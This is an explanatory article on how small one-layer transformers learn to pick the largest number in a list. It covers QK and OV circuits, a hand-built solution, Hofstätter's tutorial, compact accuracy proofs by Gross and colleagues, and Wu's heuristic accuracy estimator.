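# How small transformers find the largest number in a list

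## The task, the model and how attention can pick the largest number

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or special symbols, and gives a score to every token that could come next. Large language models are transformers with billions of learned weights, too many for anyone to read an algorithm directly from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such algorithms from trained networks, so they have often studied very small models with one narrow task. Finding the largest number in a short list is one of the simplest of these tasks. In the trained model, a single attention head, the component that moves information between positions, usually puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies that number to the output.

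For the list 3, 7, 2, 5, the right answer is 7. The model receives four tokens, one for each number, and gives its answer at the last position of the sequence, called the answer position. There it computes a score, or logit, for each possible answer and picks the number with the highest logit. Nothing in the input marks 7 as larger than 5. Before training, the two tokens are just different symbols, and the model has to learn their order from examples.

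Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 models on lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model started from random weights and went once through 384,000 random lists, 128 at a time. After each batch an optimiser (AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent) adjusted all the weights slightly in the direction that lowered the loss. For one list the loss is

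loss = log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ − ℓ*)

where ℓⱼ is the logit of number j and ℓ* the logit of the right answer. The right answer itself contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so the loss approaches zero as the other logits fall far below it. Accuracy is a cruder measure: the share of lists on which the right answer has the highest logit, by whatever margin. A training run took less than an hour on one processor, and the models averaged 99.92 percent accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists. They had trained on fewer than 2.5 percent of those lists, so memorised answers cannot account for the score.

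### From a list to logits

Gross and colleagues study a one-layer, attention-only transformer with a single attention head and no bias terms. Ordinary transformers stack many layers, each combining attention with a block of artificial neurons called an MLP; GPT-3 has 96 layers. This model has no MLP, and its steps from list to answer are few enough to write out in full.

Each token first becomes a vector. The embedding matrix E holds a row of 32 learned numbers for each of the 64 possible tokens, and the model looks up the row that belongs to the token at each position. A second learned matrix, P, holds one row of the same length for each place in the list. This row is the positional encoding, and the model adds it to the token's row. Without it, a 7 in first place and a 7 in third place would enter the head as identical vectors. If tᵢ is the number at position i, the vector there is

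hᵢ = E[tᵢ] + P[i]

This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream carries each component's output to later components but does no computing itself.

The head then scores every position. Two 32-by-32 matrices, Q and K, turn these vectors into a query at the answer position and a key at every position in the list. The attention score of position i is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the vector length d:

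aᵢ = (hₙQ) · (hᵢK) / √d

Here n stands for the last position. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

Softmax produces weights that are positive, sum to one and depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score therefore leaves the weights unchanged. Raising one score by 1 multiplies the ratio of its weight to each other weight by e, or about 2.72. In models of this type, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The answer position comes last, so it can attend to every position.

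A third matrix, V, turns the vector at each position into a value, and the head averages the values with the weights wᵢ. A fourth matrix, O, converts this average into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the answer position. The unembedding matrix U, with 32 rows and 64 columns, then turns the resulting vector at that position into 64 logits.

### QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path

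Since V, O and U act one after another with nothing in between, they multiply out into a single matrix, and the whole model fits on one line:

logits = w₁·h₁VOU + … + wₙ·hₙVOU + hₙU

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of writing a transformer. The paper expands the product of the model's layers into a sum where each term is one path from an input token to the output logits.

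The QK circuit is the product of Q and K with the embeddings at both ends. It sets the attention scores and so determines which positions the head draws on. The OV circuit is the product hᵢVOU, which gives the change in every logit if the head puts its full weight on position i. The remaining term, hₙU, is the direct path from the last token's embedding to the logits, which skips the head. The direct path alone could not do the task because it depends only on the last number, which is the largest in about 26 percent of random lists of four.

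Ignoring position, the QK and OV circuits are each a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. Each row of the QK table corresponds to a number at the answer position, and its entries are the scores that number would give to each possible number in the list. Each row of the OV table corresponds to an attended number, and its entries are the amounts that number adds to each of the 64 logits. To handle position, Gross and colleagues average the positional encodings over the four places and add the average to the token embeddings, which leaves only each place's deviation from the average. The QK circuit then splits into a token part and a position part, and so does the OV circuit. Whether the head favours, say, the second place in the list can now be judged from the size of the entries in one small matrix.

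Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the QK and OV circuits can be studied separately, even though the model always uses them together. Suppose someone runs the model once and records the attention weights, then runs it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, computed only through the OV circuit and the direct path. All of the model's nonlinearity is in the step that turns attention scores into weights, which is part of the QK circuit.

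The separation also limits what one head can do. Its attention score depends on the attended token and the last token, but its effect on the output depends only on the attended token, so it cannot single out a particular combination of attended token, last token and output. Elhage and colleagues found that in small language models, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The limit doesn't matter for finding the largest number, because if 7 is the largest number, the answer should be 7 whatever number comes last.

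### A solution built by hand

We can most easily show that such a model can pick a maximum by filling in its matrices by hand, here for the numbers 0 to 9. Each token gets a vector with 22 coordinates. The first ten identify the number, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 in the others. The next ten are left empty for the answer. Coordinate 21 holds the number's value, and coordinate 22 always holds a 1. All positional encodings are zero.

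The QK circuit needs only the last two coordinates. Let Q pick out the constant 1 at the answer position and let K pick out the size at every position. A factor in Q cancels the division by √22 and multiplies by a chosen constant s, so that

aᵢ = s · tᵢ

The constant s is the slope, the amount the attention score rises when the attended number rises by one. The query contributes only a constant, so the scores do not depend on which number is last.

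For the OV circuit, let V and O move the first ten coordinates into the ten empty ones, the answer coordinates, and multiply them by a copying strength c. U computes the logits from the answer coordinates alone, so attending to a 7 raises only the logit of 7. The direct path is zero because the answer coordinates are empty in every embedding.

With slope 1 and copying strength 20, the list 3, 7, 2, 5 gives these values:

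| Number | Attention score | Exponential of the score | Weight | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.016 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 1,096.6 | 0.862 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.117 | 2.3 |

The exponentials add up to about 1,272.5, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. Roughly 14 percent of the attention goes to numbers other than 7, so the head adds a blend of all four numbers to the residual stream. The model still answers 7 because the OV circuit copies each number's identity rather than its size. Averaging the sizes would give about 6.7, which is not a possible answer. Each number has its own coordinate in the blend, and the coordinate of 7 is by far the largest. The six numbers not in the list have a logit of 0.

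The copying strength does not affect accuracy here, but it does affect the loss. The number 7 still has the largest logit with a strength of 1, at 0.862 compared with 0.117 for the next largest. But if a second softmax turns the ten logits into probabilities, 7 gets only about 21 percent, compared with more than 99.999 percent with a strength of 20. Training to reduce the loss therefore tends to increase the copying strength even after the answers are right.

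The slope controls how strongly attention concentrates on the largest number. At slope 2, the 7 in the example gets 98 percent of the weight. Slope 1 is enough for this list but fails on 7, 6, 6, 6, where the three sixes have the same logit and together get 0.525 of the weight, while the 7 gets 0.475. With exact copying, a slope above ln 3, about 1.10, prevents every such failure for lists of four. Trained models reach about 1.24, and longer lists need a steeper slope.

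Theoretical constructions often avoid the question of slope by using hardmax, which puts all the weight on the highest score, as softmax would with an infinite slope. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) uses hardmax attention to compute several maxima at once, with one head for each. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives a construction for real-number lists of any length. Each number x becomes the vector (x, 0, 1), and self-attention writes the maximum of the list into the second coordinate at every position. A small network then compares the first two coordinates, which are equal only at positions holding the largest number.

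Building a model by hand proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The hand-built model gives each number its own coordinate, which the trained models can't do because they have only 32 coordinates for 64 numbers. Their learned vectors overlap, so attending to one number also shifts the logits of others.

### Why researchers chose this task

Anyone can compute the right answer, so there is no dispute about what the model should do. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and a computer can run the model on all of them. Gross and colleagues chose length four because it was the longest for which this exhaustive check was feasible. The model also has only 8,320 weights, with 2,048 each in E and U, 4,096 across the four matrices of the head and 128 in P. A QK or OV table has 4,096 entries and fits into a single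 picture. In the language models Elhage and colleagues studied, which had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Gross and colleagues wanted to formally prove a model's accuracy. Such proofs take a lot of work even for ordinary software, so they looked for the simplest setting to test whether knowing a model's algorithm makes a proof less work than checking every input. Others have used the task as an exercise. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the framework with the QK and OV circuits, proposed it to beginners in a list of 200 open problems. The list's browsable catalogue, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, includes "Taking the minimum or maximum of two ints" as problem 3.5, under "Beginner problems" and with difficulty A. Nearby problems include sorting a list, permuting one and continuing a Fibonacci-style sequence.

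A drawback of this simplicity is that the models lack MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues found much harder to interpret than attention heads. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, and that the answer depends largely on whether mechanistic interpretability itself will scale.

### What ablation tests and what the weights leave open

A researcher can form a hypothesis about the algorithm by reading the tables, then test it with ablation. This means removing or replacing part of the model, running it again and looking for a change in behaviour. The researcher can set the part to zero or, less drastically, replace it with an average, which keeps its typical contribution and removes only its variation.

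In the hand-built model, if every position receives a weight of 0.25 regardless of its score, then 3, 7, 2 and 5 all get a logit of 5 and the model can no longer pick the largest. If the OV circuit is set to zero, all ten logits are zero. Removing the positional encodings has no effect because they were already zero.

Gross and colleagues saw that the position part of the QK circuit had small entries and suspected that the order of the list did not affect where the head attends. To test this, they set the position part to zero in all 151 models. Mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, a shift much smaller than the spread between models, which was 0.0015 before the change. This is good evidence that attention scores based only on the numbers themselves are enough for the task. They also replaced the direct path's row for each possible last number with the same averaged row. This hardly changed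 the accuracy they could prove, so the direct path varies little with the last number.

The average can stay the same even if the ablation breaks the model's answers on a few lists and repairs them on a few others. In models with many heads, another component may also compensate for the missing one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists several questions about this backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, including whether it follows any general pattern. Ablations are easier to interpret in a model with a single head, because there is no other head to compensate.

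Weights on their own can also mislead, in several ways that Elhage and colleagues describe. Scores in different rows of a QK table are not comparable. One row can be 100 higher than another in every entry and still produce exactly the same attention, because softmax cancels any constant added to a whole row. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the rows. In a picture of the table, the differences within each row matter, and a row that is bright overall means little. In a model with several heads, one head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already handles that token.

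In a table of 64 rows, one can test for copying by checking whether each number raises its own logit more than any other. For very large tables, Elhage and colleagues relied on eigenvalues, which are positive when groups of tokens raise their own logits overall. They warned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some token that it should copy.

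The tables also do not show how much a flaw affects the model's accuracy. If the OV circuit copied the number 2 badly, the fault would stand out in the table, but 2 is the largest number in only 65 of the 16.8 million lists, and the head gives it almost no weight on nearly all the others. Finding out how often the model goes wrong requires running it on the lists or proving a statement that covers them all.

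## One attention head on lists of two to six numbers

In *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* (2023), Felix Hofstätter worked through two of Nanda's beginner problems, the maximum of a list and Fibonacci-style sequences. He wrote the post as a tutorial for newcomers who could follow the algebra of the QK and OV circuits but lacked intuition for what the circuits do in practice. Most of its evidence is pictures of attention weights and weight matrices.

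For the maximum task he trained several one-layer, attention-only transformers with a single head. The numbers ran from 0 to 63, and the residual stream and the head both had 32 dimensions, the same sizes that Gross and colleagues later used. Each model handled one list length between two and six. The lists had no answer token at the end, so each model gave its answer at the last number's position. That number therefore supplied the query and could also be the largest in the list. There are 4,096 possible lists of two numbers and about 68.7 billion lists of six.

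### Attention on single lists

Hofstätter began by running trained models on individual lists and plotting the attention weights. He showed three lists, each run through a different model, and in all three the answer position gave the most weight to the largest number.

| List | Largest number | Place in the list | Lead over the next-largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 59 | 59 | second of two | 7 |
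| 46, 41, 41 | 46 | first of three | 5 |
| 35, 14, 47, 61, 38, 54 | 61 | fourth of six | 7 |

In the first list the head attends to its own position, and in the other two it attends to an earlier one. But with only one list per model, each attention pattern could have a simpler explanation. For example, a head that always attended to the fourth position would produce the same pattern on the six-number list.

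The lists are also easy. With exact copying, as in the hand-built model, 46 beats two 41s at any slope above about 0.14, while 42 beats them only if the slope exceeds 0.69. A weakness in the head would show up first on lists where the largest number appears once and the next-largest is exactly one lower. These make up about 3 percent of random two-number lists and almost 9 percent of six-number lists.

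The pictures also include the attention from earlier positions, which Hofstätter describes as "pretty much random". He says this is because only the output at the last position matters. In a one-layer model, the head's output at an earlier position affects only the logits at that position. Those logits are not part of the loss, so making the attention from earlier positions useful would not reduce it.

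The same list always gives the same attention weights at earlier positions. All positions use the same matrices Q and K, which training has fitted to the answer position. The queries differ in their positional encoding, and training never adjusts an earlier position's encoding for use in a query. This could change in a model with a second layer, which could read what the first layer wrote at earlier positions.

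### The QK plot before and after adding position

Hofstätter next plotted the QK circuit for the two-number model, because it covers every pair of tokens at once, while an attention picture covers only one list. His first plot used only the token embeddings, and he found it "not very interpretable".

That plot left out the positional encodings. For his second plot he added the encoding of the second place to the attending number y and the encoding of the first place to the attended number x. Apart from the constant division by √32, each point then shows

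score(y → x) = (E[y] + P[2])Q · (E[x] + P[1])K

Now the pattern was clear. Whatever the last number was, larger numbers in first place received higher scores.

The plot is much stronger evidence than the three attention pictures because it has a point for each of the 4,096 possible lists of two numbers. If the scores rise from each number to the next in every row, they do so on every input the model can receive.

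The rising scores alone don't determine which of the two numbers gets more attention. For the list 58, 59, the head compares the score that 59 gives to 58 in first place with the score that 59 gives to itself in second place. Hofstätter reports that the plot of attention from the second place to itself looks similar to the plot of attention from the second place to the first. However, only the diagonal of the plot for the second place to itself can occur in practice, because the number attending and the number receiving attention are always the same.

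The overall level of the two plots matters as well as their shape. Suppose the slope were 1 and the first place had a constant bonus of 2. Both plots would still rise steadily with the attended number, but on the list 58, 59 the scores would be 60 and 59, and the head would put 73 percent of its weight on the smaller number. Ruling this out requires comparing each point in the first plot with the matching diagonal point in the second, which takes 4,032 comparisons for all lists of two different numbers. The post's evidence is the visual similarity of the plots and the single list 52, 59.

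Hofstätter printed QK plots only for lists of two numbers. The same check would still be manageable for longer lists, because each score depends only on the last number, the number it attends to and that number's position. For lists of six, five grids of 4,096 scores, plus 64 scores for the last number's attention to itself, determine the head's attention on all 68.7 billion possible lists.

### The OV plot and the eigenvalue measure of copying

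Once the head attends to the largest number, the OV circuit only has to give that number the highest logit. Hofstätter predicted this before showing the OV plot. The plot has a bright diagonal, which he reads as every number raising its own logit the most. He calls such a circuit "copying".

The diagonal supports the second half of the algorithm for all 64 numbers. It does not show how large the margins are, which matters whenever some attention goes to other numbers. The plot also leaves out two contributions to the logits. One comes from the positional encodings, which pass through the OV circuit along with the tokens and add a fixed set of 64 amounts, one per logit, for each position in the list. The other is the direct path from the last number, which Hofstätter includes in his equations but does not plot for these models.

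He also describes a way to summarise copying in one number, which he took from Elhage and colleagues. An eigenvalue of a matrix M is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, so that the matrix stretches or flips v but does not otherwise turn it. The measure is

copying = (λ₁ + … + λₙ) / (|λ₁| + … + |λₙ|)

The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and a value of 1 means that every eigenvalue is real and non-negative. The numerator equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which is the total amount by which the tokens raise their own logits. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the matrix's overall scale.

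Some eigenvalues may be complex. For a matrix of real weights, these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the top sum is still real. The blog post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* therefore adds up the real parts when applying the measure to the heads of another model.

A model with two possible numbers has a 2-by-2 OV table. In the examples below, the first row gives the logits of both numbers when the head attends to the first number, and the second row gives them when it attends to the second.

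| Rows of the table | Eigenvalues | Measure | Answer on attending to the first number | Answer on attending to the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 and 2 | 1 | first | second |
| (1, 3), (3, 1) | 4 and −2 | 0.33 | second | first |
| (5, −2), (4, −1) | 3 and 1 | 1 | first | first |
| (−2, −4), (−4, −2) | 2 and −6 | −0.5 | first | second |

The table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) copies, and the one with rows (1, 3) and (3, 1) swaps the two numbers. The vector (1, −1) stands for more of the first number and less of the second. The copying table turns it into (2, −2), which has the same direction, so the eigenvalue is 2, while the swapping table turns it into (−2, 2), so the eigenvalue is −2. Both tables have the eigenvalue 4 for the vector (1, 1), because both raise the two logits by 4 in total. That eigenvalue keeps the swapping table's measure above zero even though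 its answers are always wrong.

With rows (5, −2) and (4, −1), the measure reaches its maximum although attending to the second number produces the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues warned about this kind of exception. The measure can also fall when the answers stay the same. Subtracting 5 from every entry of the copying table gives the rows (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). Since the attention weights sum to one, this lowers both logits by 5 on every input and changes no answer, but the measure drops from 1 to −0.5.

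In Hofstätter's models, the OV table has 64 rows but passes through only 32 dimensions, so at least 32 of its eigenvalues are zero and add nothing to either sum. For a table this small, checking the diagonal row by row is a more direct test. Hofstätter gives the formula but no value for any of his models, so his case for copying depends on the plot.

### The same analysis on addition

Hofstätter also trained a model on the Fibonacci problem, and its head does something quite different. The task was to continue a sequence of two to five numbers in which each new number is the sum of the previous two. He first trained a simpler model to add two numbers. This simpler model had one layer and one head, followed by an MLP, and its vocabulary, residual stream and hidden layer all had size 128.

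In the QK plot of the addition model, the scores hardly change with the attended number, so the head gives both numbers about equal weight. An equal blend suits addition, since a + b = b + a, but it would be of little use for finding a maximum. The head only combines the two numbers, and the MLP has to compute the answer.

The MLP also complicates the OV circuit, because its nonlinear step comes between the head and the logits and the matrices no longer multiply into a single table. Hofstätter used two tables instead, one for the effect of an attended token on each neuron's input and one for the effect of each neuron on the logits. The QK circuit can be analyzed as before because the MLP comes after the attention step.

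The first of these tables looked confusing as a whole, but the inputs of single neurons rose and fell periodically as the attended number increased, so he compared the model with the transformer in Nanda's earlier analysis of modular addition, which represents numbers as waves and adds them with trigonometric identities. He concluded that his model used largely the same algorithm, though part of its performance remained unexplained. The longer Fibonacci models added numbers in the same way and used the positional encodings to find the last two.

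### Tests missing from the post

Hofstätter reports a gap between the algorithm and the model's performance for addition, but he reports no comparable check for the maximum task. The post gives no accuracy for any list length and contains no ablations. It refers readers to a notebook for "a thorough investigation" and the remaining architectural and training details.

The missing architectural details affect how far one can trust the plots. Hofstätter leaves biases and layer normalisation out of his equations for simplicity and argues that the framework still applies. Layer normalisation, a step in many transformers, rescales each vector before it reaches the head. If a trained model included this step, the rescaling could differ from one number to another and change the order of the scores in a QK plot.

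Several of the missing tests would be easy to run. A computer can run the two-number model on all 4,096 lists almost instantly and find every mistake. Another test would force the head to put all its attention weight on the largest number. Any mistakes that disappeared would have come from the spread of attention, and any that remained would come from the OV circuit or the direct path. Removing the direct path would then show which of these two caused them.

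The claims about the two-number model are the best supported, because its QK plot covers every input. For lists of three to six numbers, the post shows attention pictures for lengths three and six and states an expectation that the same rule carries over. The post does not report whether models trained from different random starting weights reach the same solution. Gross and colleagues later trained 151 models on lists of four, each from its own random starting weights.

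Work on that study's more formal approach began within months of Hofstätter's post. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where researchers record their work on Nanda's problems, has an entry dated July 10, 2023 for a notebook on "Max over a list". A link beside it leads to Jason Gross's code for formalising the task in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

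## Proving and estimating accuracy from the mechanism

Gross and colleagues could run their 151 models on every list of four numbers, so they knew exactly how accurate each one was. They could then compare that accuracy with the result of a harder method, proving a lower bound on accuracy from an explanation of the weights.

### What counts as a proof

The theorem for a model M has the form

s̄(M) ≥ b

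where s̄ is the share of lists the model answers correctly and b is the bound. Its proof has two parts. One is a computation C that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that C(M) ≤ s̄(M) for every model of this architecture, whatever its weights. Running C on a particular model then gives b. The argument never assumes that training went well. For a badly trained model, C still returns a valid bound, but a low one.

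The argument is short compared with the record of the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs. They call a proof compact if this number is small and judge its tightness by the ratio b/s̄. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid bound with no computation. Running the model on every list gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. The 102 proof strategies in the study offer different compromises between length and tightness.

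An explanation of the model shortens C by making some checks unnecessary. The proof has to set any part the explanation leaves out to whichever of its possible values most favours a wrong answer, rather than to zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this a "pessimal ablation". If the right answer's logit is still the highest, it would also be highest with the real values.

The guarantee has one gap. The argument is about exact real numbers, but the computer that runs C and the model rounds every result. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but they left this for future work.

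### From all lists to lists with three distinct numbers

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists and requires no understanding of the model. Its average bound is 0.9992, the same as the models' average accuracy, and it takes about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) operations. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64, and for lists of 20 numbers the proof would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. Gross and colleagues estimate that this is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

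Their next proof checks only what they call pure sequences, which are lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The list [3, 7, 3, 5] is pure, but [3, 7, 2, 5] is not. To cover [3, 7, 2, 5], the proof compares it with [3, 7, 3, 5] and [2, 7, 2, 5], two pure lists with the same largest and last numbers.

The hand-built model with slope 1 and copying strength 20 gives these values for the three lists. The lead is the logit of 7 minus the logit of the wrong answer.

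| List | Sum of exponentials | Lead over 5 | Lead over 3 | Lead over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 2, 5 | 1,259.8 | 15.05 | 17.41 | 17.17 |
| 3, 7, 2, 5 | 1,272.5 | 14.90 | 16.92 | 17.12 |
| 3, 7, 3, 5 | 1,285.2 | 14.76 | 16.44 | 17.07 |

In every column, the mixed list's lead lies between those of the two pure lists. This is the convexity step, and it does not depend on the numbers chosen here. The head's contribution to a lead is a fraction. Its denominator is the sum of the exponentials, and its numerator adds up each number's exponential multiplied by how much attending to that number favours 7 over the wrong answer. Changing the 2 to a 3 shifts both sums by certain amounts, and changing the 3 to a 2 shifts them by the same amounts in the opposite direction. If the pure lists have the fractions A/B and C/D, the mixed list therefore has

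(A + C) / (B + D)

Since B and D are positive, this value lies between A/B and C/D. All three lists share the last number, so the direct path adds the same amount to each lead. Therefore, if 7 wins on both pure lists, it also wins on the mixed one.

The step holds for any QK and OV tables, including those of a model that doesn't copy, but it requires the attention weights to come from softmax. With softmax, the scores determine how the weight is divided, so the largest number keeps its share. Using only the fact that a weighted average is worst when all the weight is on the worst number would give a bound of 0 percent, because a head that ignores the largest number will get the answer wrong.

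In trained models, a number's position in the list also has a small effect, so the proof has to cover every order. Gross and colleagues treat the positional part of the OV circuit separately and always use its worst value. For the positional part of the attention scores, they sort the positions by how much attention they attract and prove that the worst order puts copies of the same number next to each other in that ranking. This leaves two orders to check for each combination of numbers.

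For lists of four, there are 178,816 combinations of a largest number, a last number, a third number and how many times that third number appears. By storing intermediate results, the computation covers them all in about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

The computation then converts successful checks into a count of lists. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 10 and two of the other three places hold numbers below 40. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such lists. If the model passes the check for 38 of the 40 numbers below 40, the proof treats it as correct on every list that fills those two places from the 38, which is 3 × 38² = 4,332 lists. The proof counts the other 468 as wrong, although the model may answer many of them correctly.

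The cubic lower bound on accuracy averages 0.953 over the 151 models, about 4.6 percentage points below their actual average accuracy. Because the computation handles the lists in groups, it can also bound accuracy when inputs are not equally likely. That bound could be poor if the inputs were mostly lists counted as wrong in the proof.

Gross and colleagues applied the same proofs to another 604 models, most of them trained on longer lists with the same vocabulary of 64. They estimated the accuracy of these models by sampling because checking every possible list was infeasible.

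| Length of list | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic bound | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

The cubic proof took less than two minutes even for lists of 20 numbers. Its bound falls faster than the models' accuracy as lists get longer, but at length 20 it still guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy over all 64²⁰ possible lists, which are too many for any computer to check one by one.

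### Sub-cubic proofs

The cubic proof uses little of the mechanism beyond the division into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path. To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. For this, they relied on two regularities they had measured in the trained models: attention scores rise with the attended number, and they barely depend on the last number.

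A number far below the maximum gets very little attention, so which number it is hardly matters. The sub-cubic proofs therefore set a gap and treat all numbers at least that far below the maximum as one group. They assume the most damaging OV effect in the group, whichever of its numbers the list contains. They count any list with a number inside the gap as wrong without checking it. With a gap of 2, these would be the lists that contain the number just below their maximum, about 6 percent of lists of four.

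The proofs also separate quantities that share a number. For example, the computation finds the direct path's worst contribution over all last numbers before adding it to the OV circuit's contribution. This saves work, but it can combine two worst cases that never occur together. Suppose a lead is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number y:

| | First part | Second part | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
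| y = 20 | 0 | 9 or 10 | 9 or 10 |
| y = 30 | 10 | −1 or 0 | 9 or 10 |

The lead is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives a bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, which does not rule out a wrong answer. The "mean+diff trick" first moves the second part's average for each y, 9.5 or −0.5, into the first part. The first part is then 9.5 in both rows, and what remains of the second part is never below −0.5, so the new bound is 9.5 + (−0.5) = 9. In the best sub-cubic proof, this trick raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702. The proof takes about 2²¹ (2.1 million) operations.

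Other versions use the explanation of the QK circuit more directly. A table has rank one if it is the product of a single column and a single row, so 128 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. The trained QK tables are close to rank one. Their largest singular value, which measures the strength of the main pattern, is about 620 times the second largest. The column is nearly constant and the row rises with the attended number, so the rank-one table expresses the rule that attention depends only on the size of the attended number.

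Replacing the QK table with its rank-one version leaves a remainder that the proof has to bound. A standard bound on its overall size brings the average accuracy bound down to 0.284. Gross and colleagues instead bound the largest difference within any row, since softmax depends only on such differences. This "max row-diff trick", combined with the mean+diff trick, raises the accuracy bound to 0.675. For the direct path, a low-rank approximation with the standard error bound guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists, but with the tricks it guarantees them on 63 percent.

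### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues compare how much understanding each proof uses by calculating its unexplained dimensionality. They divide the proof into steps justified by the explanation and black boxes left to computation, then add up how many numbers it takes to specify each black box.

Brute force treats the whole model as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ lists, for a total of 64⁵ numbers, or about a billion. The cubic proof treats five tables as black boxes: the token and position parts of the QK and OV circuits, plus the direct path. These tables have a total of 12,800 entries, which is consistent with the reported figure of about 2¹⁴.

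| Proof | Average bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic, full QK table | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one QK table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest QK treatment | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the claim that a compact proof requires understanding. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since anything treated as a black box has to be computed in full. The OV circuit gives more independent support, because Gross and colleagues could neither bound it without multiplying out its matrices nor explain how 32 dimensions can copy 64 different numbers.

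### Faithful explanations and tighter bounds

In the table, the bound falls as the proof relies more on the explanation. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression rather than to understanding itself. A rank-one table leaves out real features of the model, and the proof has to assume the worst case for them.

Comparing different models under the same proof strategy separates the effect of faithfulness from that of proof length. The closer a model's QK table is to rank one, the more faithfully the rank-one explanation describes it, while the proof stays the same length. Models closer to rank one got tighter bounds. In the version with the clearest trend, a rise of 100 in the ratio between the first two singular values was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in b/s̄. This ratio, which is only one measure of faithfulness, accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness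 among the four-number models, and for between 22 and 42 percent among the models with longer lists or a larger vocabulary.

### Errors that compound

The rank-one approximation works when Gross and colleagues apply it to the QK table as a whole, but not when they apply it to the embedding, query and key matrices separately and then combine the three errors. Each error is small, and so is their actual combined effect, but the worst possible combination is orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting bound on accuracy is trivial.

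For example, a hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs usually add up to about 10 in either direction, but they could add up to 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless there is a reason to rule it out. Multiplying out the matrices rules it out by computing the combined error, but that is the work the approximation was supposed to save.

Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless because they found no pattern in them that they could use to explain them. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across a network. This would be a serious obstacle for deeper models, where errors pass through many more steps. As one remedy, they suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and reasoning about the typical case.

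### Estimating accuracy without a proof

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had already tried this on the same task for the Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' project. His model had one attention head and took ten different numbers between 1 and 64. He wanted to estimate its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the right answer, without running it on any lists.

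Wu's estimator works out how each quantity in the model is distributed over random lists, step by step from input to output. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the sorted values. To combine two quantities, it treats them as independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs of averages, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten.

For each possible right answer v, the estimate has four steps:

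1. The estimator fixes the last number and finds the distribution of attention scores, both for v and for a randomly chosen other number in the list. Apart from the grouping into tenths, this step is exact.
2. It turns the scores into attention weights. The weight on v is X/(X + Y₁ + … + Y₉), where X and the Ys are exponentials of scores. The estimator treats all ten as independent, then averages over the possible last numbers.
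3. It estimates every logit as a sum of four independent parts: the effect of attending to v, the effect of attending to the other nine numbers, the direct path from the last number and a constant from the last position's encoding.
4. It converts the logits into a probability for v.

The overall estimate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each v is the largest number. The whole calculation took about three seconds. Apart from the initial matrix products, the amount of computation grows only with the logarithm of the list length.

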